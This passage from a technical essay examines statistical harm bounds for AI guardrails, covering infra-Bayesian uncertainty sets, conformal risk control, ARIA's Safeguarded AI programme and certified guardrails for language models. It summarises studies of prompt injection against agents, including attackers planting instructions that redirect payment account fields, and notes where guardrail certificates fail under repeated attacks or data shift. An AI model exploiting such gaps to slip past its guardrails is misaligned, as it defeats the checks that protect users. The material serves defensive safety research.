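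This also solves the problem in the folder example. Suppose that under one hypothesis half of all deletions from backup drives do harm, under another one in 1,000 does, and neither covers duplicates in ordinary folders. The first hypothesis is then true, although it is far from a complete description of the files. Thousands of observations about duplicates cannot count against it. Scoring theories on harm alone had the same effect, but it applied to every theory. A class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses can also include some that cover ordinary folders and use that information to predict harm.

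Several hypotheses can be true at once, some more detailed than others. Appel and Kosoy show that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in the class does at least about as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. The remaining assumption is that the truth always lies within the sets of at least one hypothesis.

### What happens to a set when data arrive

The obvious way to update a set of distributions is to apply Bayes' rule to each one and then take the worst case, but this can lead an agent to abandon its plan after an observation it had fully expected. Infra-Bayesians avoid the problem by keeping track of what would have happened if the observation had gone the other way.

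Each member of the set has a distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda$ and an offset $b$, and it values a plan with return $g$ at $\lambda\mathbb{E}_\mu[g]+b$. After an observation, the update is

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\left(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)g]\right)$$

where $L$ is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. The first part keeps the histories that are still possible. The offset stores the expected return from those that are not. Finally, the agent rescales the set so that a certain return of 0 has value 0 and a certain return of 1 has value 1. With a single distribution, this gives Bayes' rule.

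A small example shows how the rule affects a harm estimate. The file-clearing agent will stop, with no harm done, if an alarm sounds. The set contains two distributions. The first gives a 90% chance of no alarm and, if there is no alarm, an 80% chance that the next deletion is harmless. The second gives chances of 10% and 20% for the same events. Suppose no alarm sounds.

Updating each distribution separately gives a worst-case risk of 80%. The infra-Bayesian values are 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82 for the first distribution and 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.92 for the second. The first is lower, so it is now the worst case. After rescaling, its value is 0.8, or a risk of 20%.

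The second distribution has lost its influence because it gave the silence a low probability. That makes sense for judging the plan as a whole, but 20% is not an upper bound on the risk of this particular deletion, because the risk is 80% if the second distribution is correct. A guardrail that needs a valid bound for every action has to update the distributions separately and use the higher risk.

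### What the regret bounds promise

The main theorems about infra-Bayesian agents are bounds on *regret*. Regret is the reward an agent could have guaranteed over $N$ rounds if it had known the true hypothesis from the start, minus its expected reward in the worst case that hypothesis allows. If regret grows like $\sqrt N$, the average regret per round shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

Kosoy's thesis covers bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly picks one of many actions and nothing carries over between rounds except what it has learned. The algorithm keeps a list of hypotheses that still fit the data. It picks the one with the best worst-case reward and repeats that hypothesis's best action until the results narrow the list. The expected regret is

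$$\tilde O\left(R\,S^{-1}D_Z^2\,D_W^{5/6}\sqrt N+D_Z^2\,C\right)$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. $D_Z$ is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, $D_W$ is the number of independent conditions each hypothesis imposes, and $C$ is the range of the reward. $R$ depends on how the hypotheses are scaled. $S$ measures the angle at which a hypothesis's set meets the boundary of the possible outcomes, and the bound gets worse as the two come close to touching at a tangent. The number of actions doesn't appear and can be infinite. If a suitable gap separates hypotheses that recommend different actions, the regret grows only like $\ln N$.

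The proof needs four assumptions. Each hypothesis restricts only the expected value of the outcome, through linear equations. The reward is a convex function of the outcome, and its rate of change is bounded. Each hypothesis is defined by a fixed number of unknown parameters, which enter linearly.

The restriction to equations is awkward for safety, since "this action does harm at most 1% of the time" is an inequality. Kosoy reports that simple problems with inequalities often have poor regret bounds, and proves a lower bound for a family of hypotheses that come arbitrarily close to inequalities. In 21 dimensions, regret in that family can grow like $N^{0.9}$ over $N$ rounds, so the average regret per round falls by only about a fifth when the number of rounds rises tenfold.

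Appel and Kosoy allow any convex sets and prove a general bound that depends on how hard it is to tell hypotheses apart while acting well. They apply it to two problems, with these results for $T$ rounds or episodes (leaving out logarithms and parameters that both bounds share):

| Problem | Earlier bound | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust linear bandits with $Z$ dimensions | $Z^2\sqrt T$ | $Z\sqrt T$ |
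| Episodes of $H$ steps with $S$ states and $A$ actions | $H^2(SA)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$ | $H\sqrt{S^3A\,T}$ |

The hypotheses in the second problem are inequalities, which makes them manageable when there are finitely many states and actions. One factor of $H$ in the improvement comes from an added assumption that caps the total reward in an episode. Their algorithm is not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can match it.

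The learning part works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who, if the hypothesis is true, makes money when the market's prediction lies outside that hypothesis's set. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can hold more than this total, so the market's predictions can't keep falling outside a true hypothesis's set for long. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the total error against any true hypothesis in a finite class $\mathcal H$, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most $\ln(2|\mathcal H|/\delta)$. For a million hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 19. This bound grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, whereas the cautious set's bound grows in proportion to the number.

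Another bettor wins money when the predictions are too optimistic about reward, which yields something like a harm bound. If the reward is 1 for no harm and 0 for harm, then with 99% probability the market's predictions over 10,000 actions fall short of the true expected number of harms by at most about 470. Over 100 million actions the limit is about 47,000, or one per 2,100 actions. This is useful for a common and minor harm, but it allows far too many catastrophes and places no limit on any single action.

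Exploration is also a problem, because Kosoy's algorithm uses the worst case within each hypothesis but picks the most favourable hypothesis that still fits the data. An agent running it may try a dangerous action because one untested hypothesis guarantees a good result. In a bandit problem the agent loses at most one round's reward that way, and in the episodic problem every episode starts afresh. Neither protection applies when an agent wipes a company's only backup, because the loss is permanent.

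### A first implementation

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner and tested it on very small problems. In the most relevant problem, an agent chooses between two options, one that gives a reward 70% of the time and one that does so 30% of the time. In a risky world, the better option also has a small chance of causing a catastrophe with a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns ordinary probabilities to which option is better, but treats whether the world is risky as Knightian uncertainty, which means it assigns no probability to it.

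When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent that maximized expected reward did equally well if its prior was right. If its prior gave risky worlds a probability of 1%, the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 65% of runs, and its median regret was about 610, compared with 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent.

When 99% of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution gave it a median regret of 39.6, a hundred times that of the Bayesian agent with the right prior. An agent would lose the same amount by choosing the worse option 99 times. The infra-Bayesian agent had no catastrophes, while the Bayesian agent had a catastrophe in 1.5% of runs.

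In this experiment the Bayesian agent had a bad prior, but both agents' hypothesis classes included the risky world. The experiment therefore shows the value of worst-case reasoning when the prior is wrong, but gives little evidence about what happens when the true world is missing from the class. Someone still had to think of the trap and include it in the infra-Bayesian agent's class. Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that their agents' regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and that scaling the method to large hypothesis classes is an open problem.

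### ARIA's work on imprecise world models

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this approach. David Dalrymple, the lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched its Safeguarded AI programme. In its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the agency asked for world models that define classes of probabilistic models. A system would count as safe only if, under every model in the class, the probability of harm stayed below a limit set by society. The agency called credal sets an "elegant baseline" for combining chance with things left undetermined, and offered up to £3.5 million for the first year of theoretical work. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* summary of the chosen teams lists imprecise probability among their fields. Appel and Kosoy also name ARIA as a funder.

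The programme has since changed course. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he had stopped a plan to fund specialised machine learning because general AI models were improving so fast that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work to its mathematical toolkit.

Nora Ammann has since taken over as director. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), she still wants a framework that handles both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. She presents imprecise models as a later addition to what the tools can describe, after deterministic and ordinary probabilistic ones. But she now thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to deploy powerful AI only behind verified gatekeepers, and she puts cybersecurity first.

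In late November 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page listed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million in funding. ARIA also confirmed there that it would not go ahead with a planned call for applications in physical systems. The new projects aim for machine-checked proofs that software and hardware are correct. The programme ends in late 2027 and still has imprecise world models as a theoretical goal, but these projects will probably reveal little about whether a worst-case harm bound over such models is practical.

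### Whether the set is large enough

Critics can object that this approach still requires a form of realizability. The designer no longer has to include the true theory, but must include a set that contains the truth, and no observation can prove that a set is large enough. If the set is too small, the guardrail's figure can still be too low. A set of all possible distributions certainly contains the truth, but its worst case is always certain harm, so the guardrail would block everything.

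Much smaller sets can also block nearly everything. Suppose a guardrail blocks any action whose worst-case risk exceeds one in 1,000, and the designer allows for an error of 0.01 nats in the theory. By the formula for the KL ball, the guardrail then permits an action only if its risk under the theory is below about one in 60 million. If the threshold is 1% instead, the guardrail permits actions whose risk under the theory is as high as about 0.16%.

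Appel and Kosoy reply that partial claims about the world are easier to get right than complete ones. A less specific hypothesis is true in more possible worlds. An exact description of the physical world would be far too large for any agent to use, but a household robot can have a precise model of its own movements and a loose one of the people around it, whose behaviour may change in response to the robot. Infra-Bayesianism is one way to develop Bengio and colleagues' suggestion that a harm bound might rest on partial explanations.

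The reply is convincing for features of the world that don't affect harm, such as the duplicates in the folder example, but weaker for harm itself. If a hypothesis leaves the harm of an action entirely open, the worst case is 100%. A lower figure requires a claim about harm, and that claim has to be true.

Some claims of this kind are fairly easy to support. Engineers might assert that a file with a verified copy on another machine can be restored at least 99.9% of the time, no matter who needs it or why. They can test this without doing any harm, and about 3,000 successful restorations in a row would support it with 95% confidence. The claim could still fail if the agent or an attacker damaged both copies at once. If the claim holds, deleting the original carries a risk of at most 0.1%, and the engineers don't need a theory of how people use their files. The claim doesn't cover files without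 a copy, so the guardrail has to block their deletion.

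## The view that a guarantee should not depend on a true model

A worst case over a set of models is a valid bound only if the true model is in the set. Some researchers drop that condition too. They prove that a total loss or an error rate stays low, either on every possible sequence of data or under assumptions about how the data were sampled, without estimating how likely the next action is to cause harm.

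### Predicting almost as well as the best theory

In prediction with expert advice, a forecaster combines the predictions of many experts, sees the outcome, and repeats. The aim is to lose little more than the best expert does in hindsight. If the experts are the theories in a hypothesis class and the loss is log-loss, the Bayesian average of the theories already achieves this. The case for a broad prior relied on a limit of this kind for the true theory. The limit holds for every theory in the class, true or not, because the probability that the average gives to a sequence is a sum with one term per theory:

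$$P_{\text{mix}}(z_{1:t})=\sum_{\tau'}P(\tau')\,P_{\tau'}(z_{1:t})\;\ge\;P(\tau)\,P_\tau(z_{1:t})$$

Taking minus the logarithm of both ends gives

$$-\ln P_{\text{mix}}(z_{1:t})\;\le\;-\ln P_\tau(z_{1:t})+\ln\frac{1}{P(\tau)}$$

The left side is the average's total log-loss, and the last term is the most by which that loss can exceed the total log-loss of theory $\tau$. The data can come from an opponent or from an agent that picks its own observations.

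The allowance never grows, but it is large compared with the loss from missing one rare harm. A forecaster that gives a harm a probability of one in a million loses 13.8 nats if the harm happens. Five such losses add up to 69.1 nats, just within the 69.3 nats allowed for a theory with prior weight $2^{-100}$. The inequality can still hold, therefore, when the forecaster misses five harms that this theory predicted with certainty.

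A Bayesian average can use up the allowance this way. Suppose every deletion from a backup drive does harm. A perfect theory with prior weight $2^{-100}$ predicts this, while a rival with the rest of the weight puts the risk at one in a million and makes the same predictions as the perfect theory about everything else. Each harmful deletion multiplies the odds in favour of the perfect theory by a million. The average still estimates the risk at about one in a million before each of the first four deletions and about two in a million before the fifth, then jumps to 44% before the sixth.

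The same inequality limits the number of surprises in general. If a theory's total log-loss is $L_\tau$, the number of harms that the average rated at $p$ or less is at most

$$\frac{L_\tau+\ln(1/P(\tau))}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For a perfect theory with weight $2^{-100}$ and $p$ = 1%, that is 15 surprises over the system's whole life. Whether this is an excellent or a terrible record depends on whether each surprise is a lost duplicate or a wiped backup.

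The comparison also guarantees little when even the best theory is inaccurate. An average that matches the folder theory satisfies the inequality but underestimates the risk on backup drives by a factor of 500.

### Ranking a new case among old ones

Conformal prediction requires the data to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable, but it makes no comparison with a theory. I.i.d. data are exchangeable, and so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. An agent that starts with the safest folders produces data that are neither exchangeable nor i.i.d.

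Suppose a guardrail gives every action a suspicion score, and its operators have records of 99 harmful actions. A new harmful action arrives that is exchangeable with those 99. If there are no ties, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the 100. If the guardrail blocks every action that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of the 99, it misses the new action only when that action is among the lowest five of the 100, which has a probability of 5%.

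This argument doesn't require a good score. A completely uninformative score also gives a 5% miss rate, but the guardrail then blocks about 95% of harmless actions as well. The score could even be a Bayesian estimate of harm from a class of theories that omits the true one. The omission would cause more false alarms, but it would not raise the miss rate.

The 5% is an average over the new action and the 99 records the operators happened to collect, so the true miss rate for a particular set of records may be higher. About one set in 40 leads to a threshold that misses more than 10% of harmful actions.

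Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method from misses to other losses, provided that the loss never rises as the guardrail gets stricter. Write $L_i(\lambda)$ for the loss on calibration case $i$ at strictness $\lambda$, $B$ for the largest possible loss and $\kappa$ for the target. The operator picks the least strict $\lambda$ for which

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+B}{n+1}\;\le\;\kappa$$

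The extra $B$ stands in for the unseen loss on the next case. The expected loss on that case is then at most $\kappa$. If a stricter setting can raise the loss, the method may fail completely, and the paper constructs examples whose expected loss is arbitrarily close to $B$. The share of false statements among those a filter keeps can rise in this way, because a stricter filter may remove true statements faster than false ones.

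### When the data shift

The easiest shift to handle is a known change in the mix of requests. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani et al., 2019) weights each calibration case by how much more common such cases are in deployment than in the calibration data. The guarantee holds only if a given request has the same chance of harm as before and the operator knows these ratios or can estimate them very accurately.

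Weighting also reduces the effective sample size, as *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) points out. Suppose only ten of 10,000 calibration deletions are from backup drives, but half of the deletions in deployment are. Each of the ten then gets a weight of about 500 and each of the others about 0.5. The effective sample size, usually measured as the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 40. If the calibration data contain no deletions from backup drives, no set of weights can correct for their absence.

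When nobody knows the ratios, the guarantee can include an allowance for drift. Rahman, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, give a simple version based on work by Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability*. If a loss between 0 and 1 averages at most $\kappa$ under the old distribution $P$, then under a new distribution $Q$ it averages at most

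$$\kappa+d_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)$$

where $d_{\mathrm{TV}}$ is the total variation distance. A target of 1% and a distance of 5% give a limit of 6%. Someone has to know the distance, though, and for a target of one in a million even a distance of 0.1% makes the limit a thousand times worse.

An agent's own choices also cause shifts. Fannjiang and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design*, define a setting in which past data determine which inputs come next, while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays fixed. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*, prove that conformal prediction extends in theory to any joint distribution. They call the general version exceedingly impractical to compute, but derive workable algorithms for shifts that an agent causes. These shifts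 are easier to handle because the agent's policy gives the probability of each choice.

Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, use this to decide how far an agent may depart from old behaviour. They start with a safe policy, whose average loss already meets the target, and a new policy trained for performance. The agent then acts according to

$$\pi_\beta(a\mid x)\;\propto\;\min\left(\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid x),\;\beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a\mid x)\right)$$

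Before rescaling, each action's probability is at most $\beta$ times its probability under the safe policy. The algorithm raises $\beta$ in steps. At each step it reweights past records to estimate the loss, adds an allowance for the unseen next case, and stops before the total exceeds the target. The expected loss is then at most the target plus a term that depends on how much $\beta$ would change if one record were replaced.

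They tested the method on a design problem that imitates the search for useful biological sequences. Without the limit, more than 80% of the new policy's proposals soon broke the constraints. The limit kept the agent's violations under control, and at loose targets above 60% the agent even found slightly better designs, probably because it wasted fewer trials. Computing the exact weights would take too much computation, so the experiments used approximations that the theorem doesn't strictly cover.

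Under this rule, an action that the safe policy never takes keeps a probability of zero, so an agent that has never touched a backup drive can't start doing so. Prinster and colleagues write that their guarantee holds on average over contexts and calibration data. They consider it suitable for deciding whether to deploy a policy, but less informative about whether a particular action is safe in a particular context.

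### A guarantee for every sequence

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, assume nothing about the shift. After each round, their method adjusts the error level it aims for. Let $\mathrm{err}_t$ be 1 if round $t$ produced an error and 0 otherwise, and let $\gamma$ be the step size:

$$\kappa_{t+1}=\kappa_t+\gamma\,(\kappa-\mathrm{err}_t)$$

In their setting, the forecaster names a set of possible outcomes, and an error is an outcome outside the set. Each error makes the next set larger and each success makes it a little smaller. If $\kappa_t$ falls below 0, the set includes everything and no error is possible. If it rises above 1, the set is empty and an error is certain. The level therefore stays between $-\gamma$ and $1+\gamma$, and adding up the updates over $T$ rounds gives

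$$\left|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\kappa\right|\;\le\;\frac{\max(\kappa_1,\,1-\kappa_1)+\gamma}{T\gamma}$$

Gibbs and Candès use a step size of 0.005. With 10,000 rounds and a target and starting level of 1%, the right side is 0.995/50, or about two percentage points. Nearly all of that margin allows for too few errors. The same sum shows that the number of errors can exceed $\kappa T$ by at most $(\kappa_1+\gamma)/\gamma$, which is three here, for a total of at most 103 errors.

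That upper limit also applies to a guardrail that blocks everything when $\kappa_t$ falls below 0, where an error means allowing a harmful action. The limit holds with certainty on every sequence, but Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, describe this type of guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it holds only on average over the stream of data.

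The errors can all occur in a row. With the same settings, 19,800 harmless rounds raise the level from 1% to 100%, and the guardrail then allows everything. If every later action is harmful but scores low enough to pass any threshold short of a total block, the guardrail allows the first 203 before it blocks everything. That is 203 errors in about 20,000 rounds, or roughly 1%, as the theorem guarantees.

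The denominator of the error rate also matters. If a guardrail blocks 99 of 100 actions and the one it allows does harm, the error rate is 1% per request but 100% per allowed action. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested methods with a target error rate of 10% among released answers, on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text, with the option of withholding an answer. When the thresholds came from one dataset and the questions from another, ordinary conformal risk control missed the target in 14 of 16 cases. So did an adaptive method in the style of Gibbs and Candès, at all seven step sizes.

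Kotte proves that no step size could have solved the problem. If a method has outcomes only for the answers it releases, and the data may shift in any way, it cannot both release answers and guarantee the error rate among them at all times. A monitor that also had outcomes for the withheld answers met the target in all 16 cases. Getting that feedback for a harmful action would require finding out what the action would have done if the guardrail had allowed it.

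Some targets also require a guardrail to block many requests. If a share $\mu$ of all requests is harmful, keeping the harmful share of allowed requests to at most $\kappa$ means blocking at least $(\mu-\kappa)/(1-\kappa)$ of all requests. For example, if half of backup deletions are harmful and the target is 1%, the guardrail has to block at least 49.5% of them, even if it can identify exactly which ones are harmful.

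Developers have begun to use long-run guarantees to supervise AI systems. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds an oversight algorithm on conformal decision theory, which limits average risk over time without assumptions about the distribution.

### Counting harms in repeated trials

The most direct way to limit a harm rate is to run many independent trials under the same conditions and count the harms. If there are none in $n$ trials, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which such a clean record would have a probability of only 5%:

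$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. With one harm in $n$ trials, the limit is about $4.7/n$.

After the 25 harmless deletions in the file example, where the i.i.d. Bayesian bound failed, the 95% sampling limit is 11.3%, above the true rate of 10%. This limit needs no prior and no list of theories, but it falls slowly, so reaching a limit of one in a million takes about three million harmless trials. The 95% describes the procedure, which gives a limit below the true rate in at most 5% of samples, whatever that rate is. The operator can't tell whether the sample at hand is one of them.

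Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, study the probability that a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Their new method gives a lower bound on this probability, not an upper bound. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so its possible answers form a tree with a known probability on every branch. The algorithm follows the branches that the model's internal activity suggests lead to harm, then adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Any harmful answers it misses would only increase the total, so the true probability is certain to be at least this sum.

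Their upper limits come from ordinary sampling, using the exact binomial method of Clopper and Pearson (1934). One prompt asked Llama 3.2 3B for the ingredients of an explosive, and an answer counted as harmful if it named any of three chemicals. At the highest randomness setting, the search showed that the probability of harm was at least about four in ten million, while sampling gave an upper limit of 5.2%. For a similar prompt to Phi-4, the lower limit was about two in 100 trillion and the upper limit was 26%. The upper limits are loose because the budget was only 1,000 tokens. These limits correspond to about 70 sampled answers in the first case and 12 in the second.

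The lower bound can justify withdrawing a model or retraining it on the harmful answers found, but it can't justify allowing anything, because the risk can be large even when the bound is tiny.

### Guardrails with certified error rates

In 2026, several groups applied these methods to guardrails for language models. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails*, use a general-purpose language model as the guardrail. Many such models return only a verdict, with no score for an operator to put a threshold on, so the researchers calibrate the model's instructions instead. They generate 20 candidate prompts, count how many held-out attacks each one misses, and compute an upper confidence limit for each prompt's miss rate, dividing the permitted chance of failure among the 20. Of the prompts whose limit is below the target, they choose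 the one that lets through the largest number of harmless requests. With a total failure probability of 10%, certifying a miss rate of 10% this way takes at least 51 attack examples, even for a prompt that catches every attack.

A second version writes new prompts in response to earlier results. It reveals only coarse information about the held-out attacks, so repeated testing doesn't invalidate the limits. Jawad and colleagues tested both versions on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text the model reads. The fixed list of 20 contained no certifiable prompt in four of 12 settings, while the second version found one in all 12. Every certified prompt met its target on new test data. With GPT-5.4 mini and a 10% target, one prompt missed 1% of attacks and let through 78% of harmless requests. With a 30% target, the figures were 18% and 89%.

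The certificate covers one attack drawn at random. Against a guardrail that misses 10% of attacks, an attacker with 40 independent tries would have a 98.5% chance of succeeding at least once. But in a test of the prompt certified at 10%, at most 7% of attackers succeeded within 100 tries, compared with 80% against a prompt from a standard optimiser. Jawad and colleagues don't count this result as part of the guarantee. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of attacks or the underlying model changes.

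*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies a system that checks an answer while a model is writing it. When a guardrail model flags a claim, the system goes back and rewrites it. This took about seven seconds per answer, compared with more than 40 for writing ten answers and choosing the safest. Measured risks stayed below the 10% target in every certified configuration. But the proof limits only the average risk over prompts like those in the calibration set, and it defines risk as one minus the probability the guardrail model assigns to "safe". An answer that the guardrail model wrongly rates as safe therefore counts as safe in the certificate.

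Rahman and colleagues show that an average violation rate can hide the worst failures. When an agent fills in the fields of a payment, untrusted text may reasonably influence the message but never the account number. Critical fields like the account number, which determine where an action goes, made up about 12% of their data. A 1% limit on violations across all fields therefore allows violations in about 8% of the critical ones. In one benchmark, a guardrail with an overall target of 10% had a violation rate of only 2.9% but let through every attacked critical field.

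Rahman and colleagues address this by setting a separate threshold for each kind of field. With a 1% target, violations in the critical fields fell to between 0% and 0.3% across six models. But in their main comparison, the guardrail also blocked or changed 30.6% of harmless fields, and rejecting flagged calls outright cut the share of completed tasks from 35.1% to 9.9%. They write that they certify rates over populations of fields, not the safety of an individual tool call.

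### Why no single action is covered

The guarantees average over different things:

| Method | What it limits | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian average of theories | Extra log-loss compared with any one theory | Nothing random; it adds up losses over time |
| Conformal risk control | Expected loss on the next request | Requests and calibration samples |
| Conformal policy control | Expected loss of the constrained policy | Contexts, actions and calibration samples |
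| Adaptive conformal inference | Share of rounds with an error | Time, on any sequence |
| Certified guardrail prompt | Share of attacks missed | Attacks like those in the calibration set; the limit may fail for a small share of calibration samples |
| Repeated trials of one prompt | Probability of a harmful answer | The model's possible answers to that prompt; the limit may fail for a small share of samples |

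Repeated trials come closest to covering a single decision, because the prompt is fixed. An operator can run them by asking a model the same question 3,000 times, but can't repeat the deletion of a file under the same conditions to measure how often somebody needed it.

No proof could remove the averaging without adding assumptions about how harm depends on the request. Suppose one kind of deletion makes up one request in a million, and the calibration data are 10,000 i.i.d. requests. There is a 99% chance that the data include no deletion of this kind, in which case they can't be used to tell a world where such deletions are always harmless from one where they always do harm. A 95% limit on the risk of this kind of deletion has to be 100% in at least 95% of samples from the harmful world. It must then also be 100% in at least 94% of samples from the harmless world, where the guardrail would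 be blocking a safe action.

Smaller groups make the average more relevant, but each group needs its own data. By the rule for clean records, each group needs about 300 cases for a 1% limit. Rahman and colleagues had only about 91 fields containing passwords and similar credentials across all six models, enough for a limit of about 3%. To certify a 1% target, they had to pool these fields with other high-risk ones, so the certificate covers the pool as a whole, not the credentials alone.

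## Do dependent data break the bound by themselves?

In the fair-coin example that Bengio and colleagues cite against dependent data, the problem is a missing theory. Dependence and a missing theory are easy to confuse because an agent with dependent data often also has a model that gets the dependence wrong. When the model is right, dependence can break the i.i.d. rule's bound but not the cautious set's. The i.i.d. rule reports the harm estimate of the theory with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability.

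### When the theories describe the data correctly

Remark B.2 in the appendix by Bengio and colleagues has two theories that disagree only about the first observation. After that, both treat every observation as a fair coin flip. For the file-clearing agent, the first observation might be a message, on its first morning, that last night's backup succeeded. Suppose the true theory gives this message a probability of 10%, a rival gives it 100%, and the two have equal prior weights. If the message arrives, the posterior of the true theory is

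$$\frac{0.5\times0.1}{0.5\times0.1+0.5\times1}\approx0.09$$

It stays at 0.09 forever, because the theories predict everything afterwards equally well.

Now suppose the true theory puts the risk of a deletion at 50% and the rival puts it at 10%. The i.i.d. rule compares 0.09 × 0.5 = 0.045 with 0.91 × 0.1 = 0.091 and picks the rival. It then reports a risk of 10%, however many observations follow. This happens with probability 10%. With $\delta$ = 0.05, the guarantee for the cautious set requires $\alpha$ below 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. Any such set keeps the true theory, so the guardrail reports 50%.

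This example also shows why the floor under the true theory's weight can't be raised in general. If the true theory starts with a prior weight of 1%, its weight has a 10% chance of falling to about 0.101%, just above the floor of 0.1% for $\delta$ = 0.1.

The observations in this example are independent, but they don't all have the same distribution. The i.i.d. proof relies on every new observation giving another chance to tell the theories apart, and here only the first one does. Dependence can have the same effect, for example if every later message is a copy of the first.

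Many kinds of dependent data do keep supplying evidence. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) credits Shalizi (2009) with extending the theorems on posterior concentration to dependent data. Shalizi's proof relies on the log-likelihood per observation converging. In the backup example, that average can't distinguish the theories, because the evidence comes from one message and its contribution to the average shrinks to zero as observations accumulate.

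The i.i.d. rule doesn't always fail on dependent data. In an experiment by Bengio and colleagues, an agent chose among ten options whose rewards depended on an unknown string of ten zeros and ones, and a reward above a certain level counted as harm. The agent's choices changed with its beliefs, so the data weren't i.i.d., but the hypothesis class contained the true string. A guardrail using the i.i.d. rule was about as cautious as one using the cautious set with a low $\alpha$.

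### When the model counts copies as independent

Suppose a certain incident report has a 40% chance of appearing under the true theory and an 80% chance under a rival with the same prior weight. The report appears, and the company's log ends up with 20 copies of it. A model that recognises the copies counts one observation, and the true theory keeps a third of the posterior. A model that treats the copies as independent multiplies the odds on the true theory by

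$$\left(\frac{0.4}{0.8}\right)^{20}\approx9.5\times10^{-7}$$

The posterior of the true theory then falls to about one in a million, below any cut-off a designer is likely to choose.

This happens whenever the report appears, which is 40% of the time. If the model were correct, the probability of the true theory falling that low at any point would be at most about two in a million. If the report doesn't appear and the log instead holds 20 copies of an all-clear, the same mistake produces odds of 3.5 billion to one in favour of the true theory. The guardrail therefore produces extreme odds in both cases, and those odds favour the wrong theory 40% of the time.

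The proof for dependent data requires that the inverse weight of the true theory never rise on average. When one report is copied 20 times, the inverse weight starts at 2. If the copies are counted once, its expected value after the report is 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1.33 = 2. If they are counted as independent, the expected value is about 419,000. The proof cancels the true probability of the data against the probability used in Bayes' rule, which works only if the two are equal. The true probability of the 20 identical reports is 0.4, but treating them as independent gives $0.4^{20}$, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸.

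This is misspecification, because no theory in the class describes the data. The supposedly true theory is right about each report taken alone but wrong about how the reports depend on each other. The weakened guarantee for a nearly right theory doesn't help much, because its factor $K$ is about 36 million here.

The remedy is to model the copying. Tempering with $\eta$ = 1/20 would also give exactly the right posterior, since 20 copies would then count as one observation. But if some reports have two copies and others have 500, no single value of $\eta$ corrects them all.

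People make a related mistake when they ignore a correlation. In their review, Esponda and Pouzo describe a buyer who assumes that sellers' asking prices are unrelated to the quality of their goods. The buyer correctly learns the average quality of goods sold at the price they offer, but doesn't realise that a higher price would attract better ones, and so offers too little. Buying more at the same price doesn't reveal the mistake, because the offer determines which goods the buyer sees.

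### When the guardrail's decisions select the data

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) uses this example to explain *selective labels*, which are outcomes that can be observed after one decision but not the other. The same problem arises with actions that a guardrail blocks. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), a deployed model accepts only one type of case, and all the outcomes observed after that are the same. Retraining on the accepted cases can't show what would have happened to the others.

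Selection doesn't invalidate the cautious-set bound if the choice of action depends only on the recorded history. Write $h$ for that history and $\pi(a\mid h)$ for the probability that the agent and guardrail together choose action $a$. Under theory $\tau$, the probability of the action and its outcome $z$ is

$$\pi(a\mid h)\,P_\tau(z\mid a,h)$$

The first factor is the same for every theory, so it cancels in Bayes' rule. Conformal methods for shifts that an agent causes also rely on knowing this factor.

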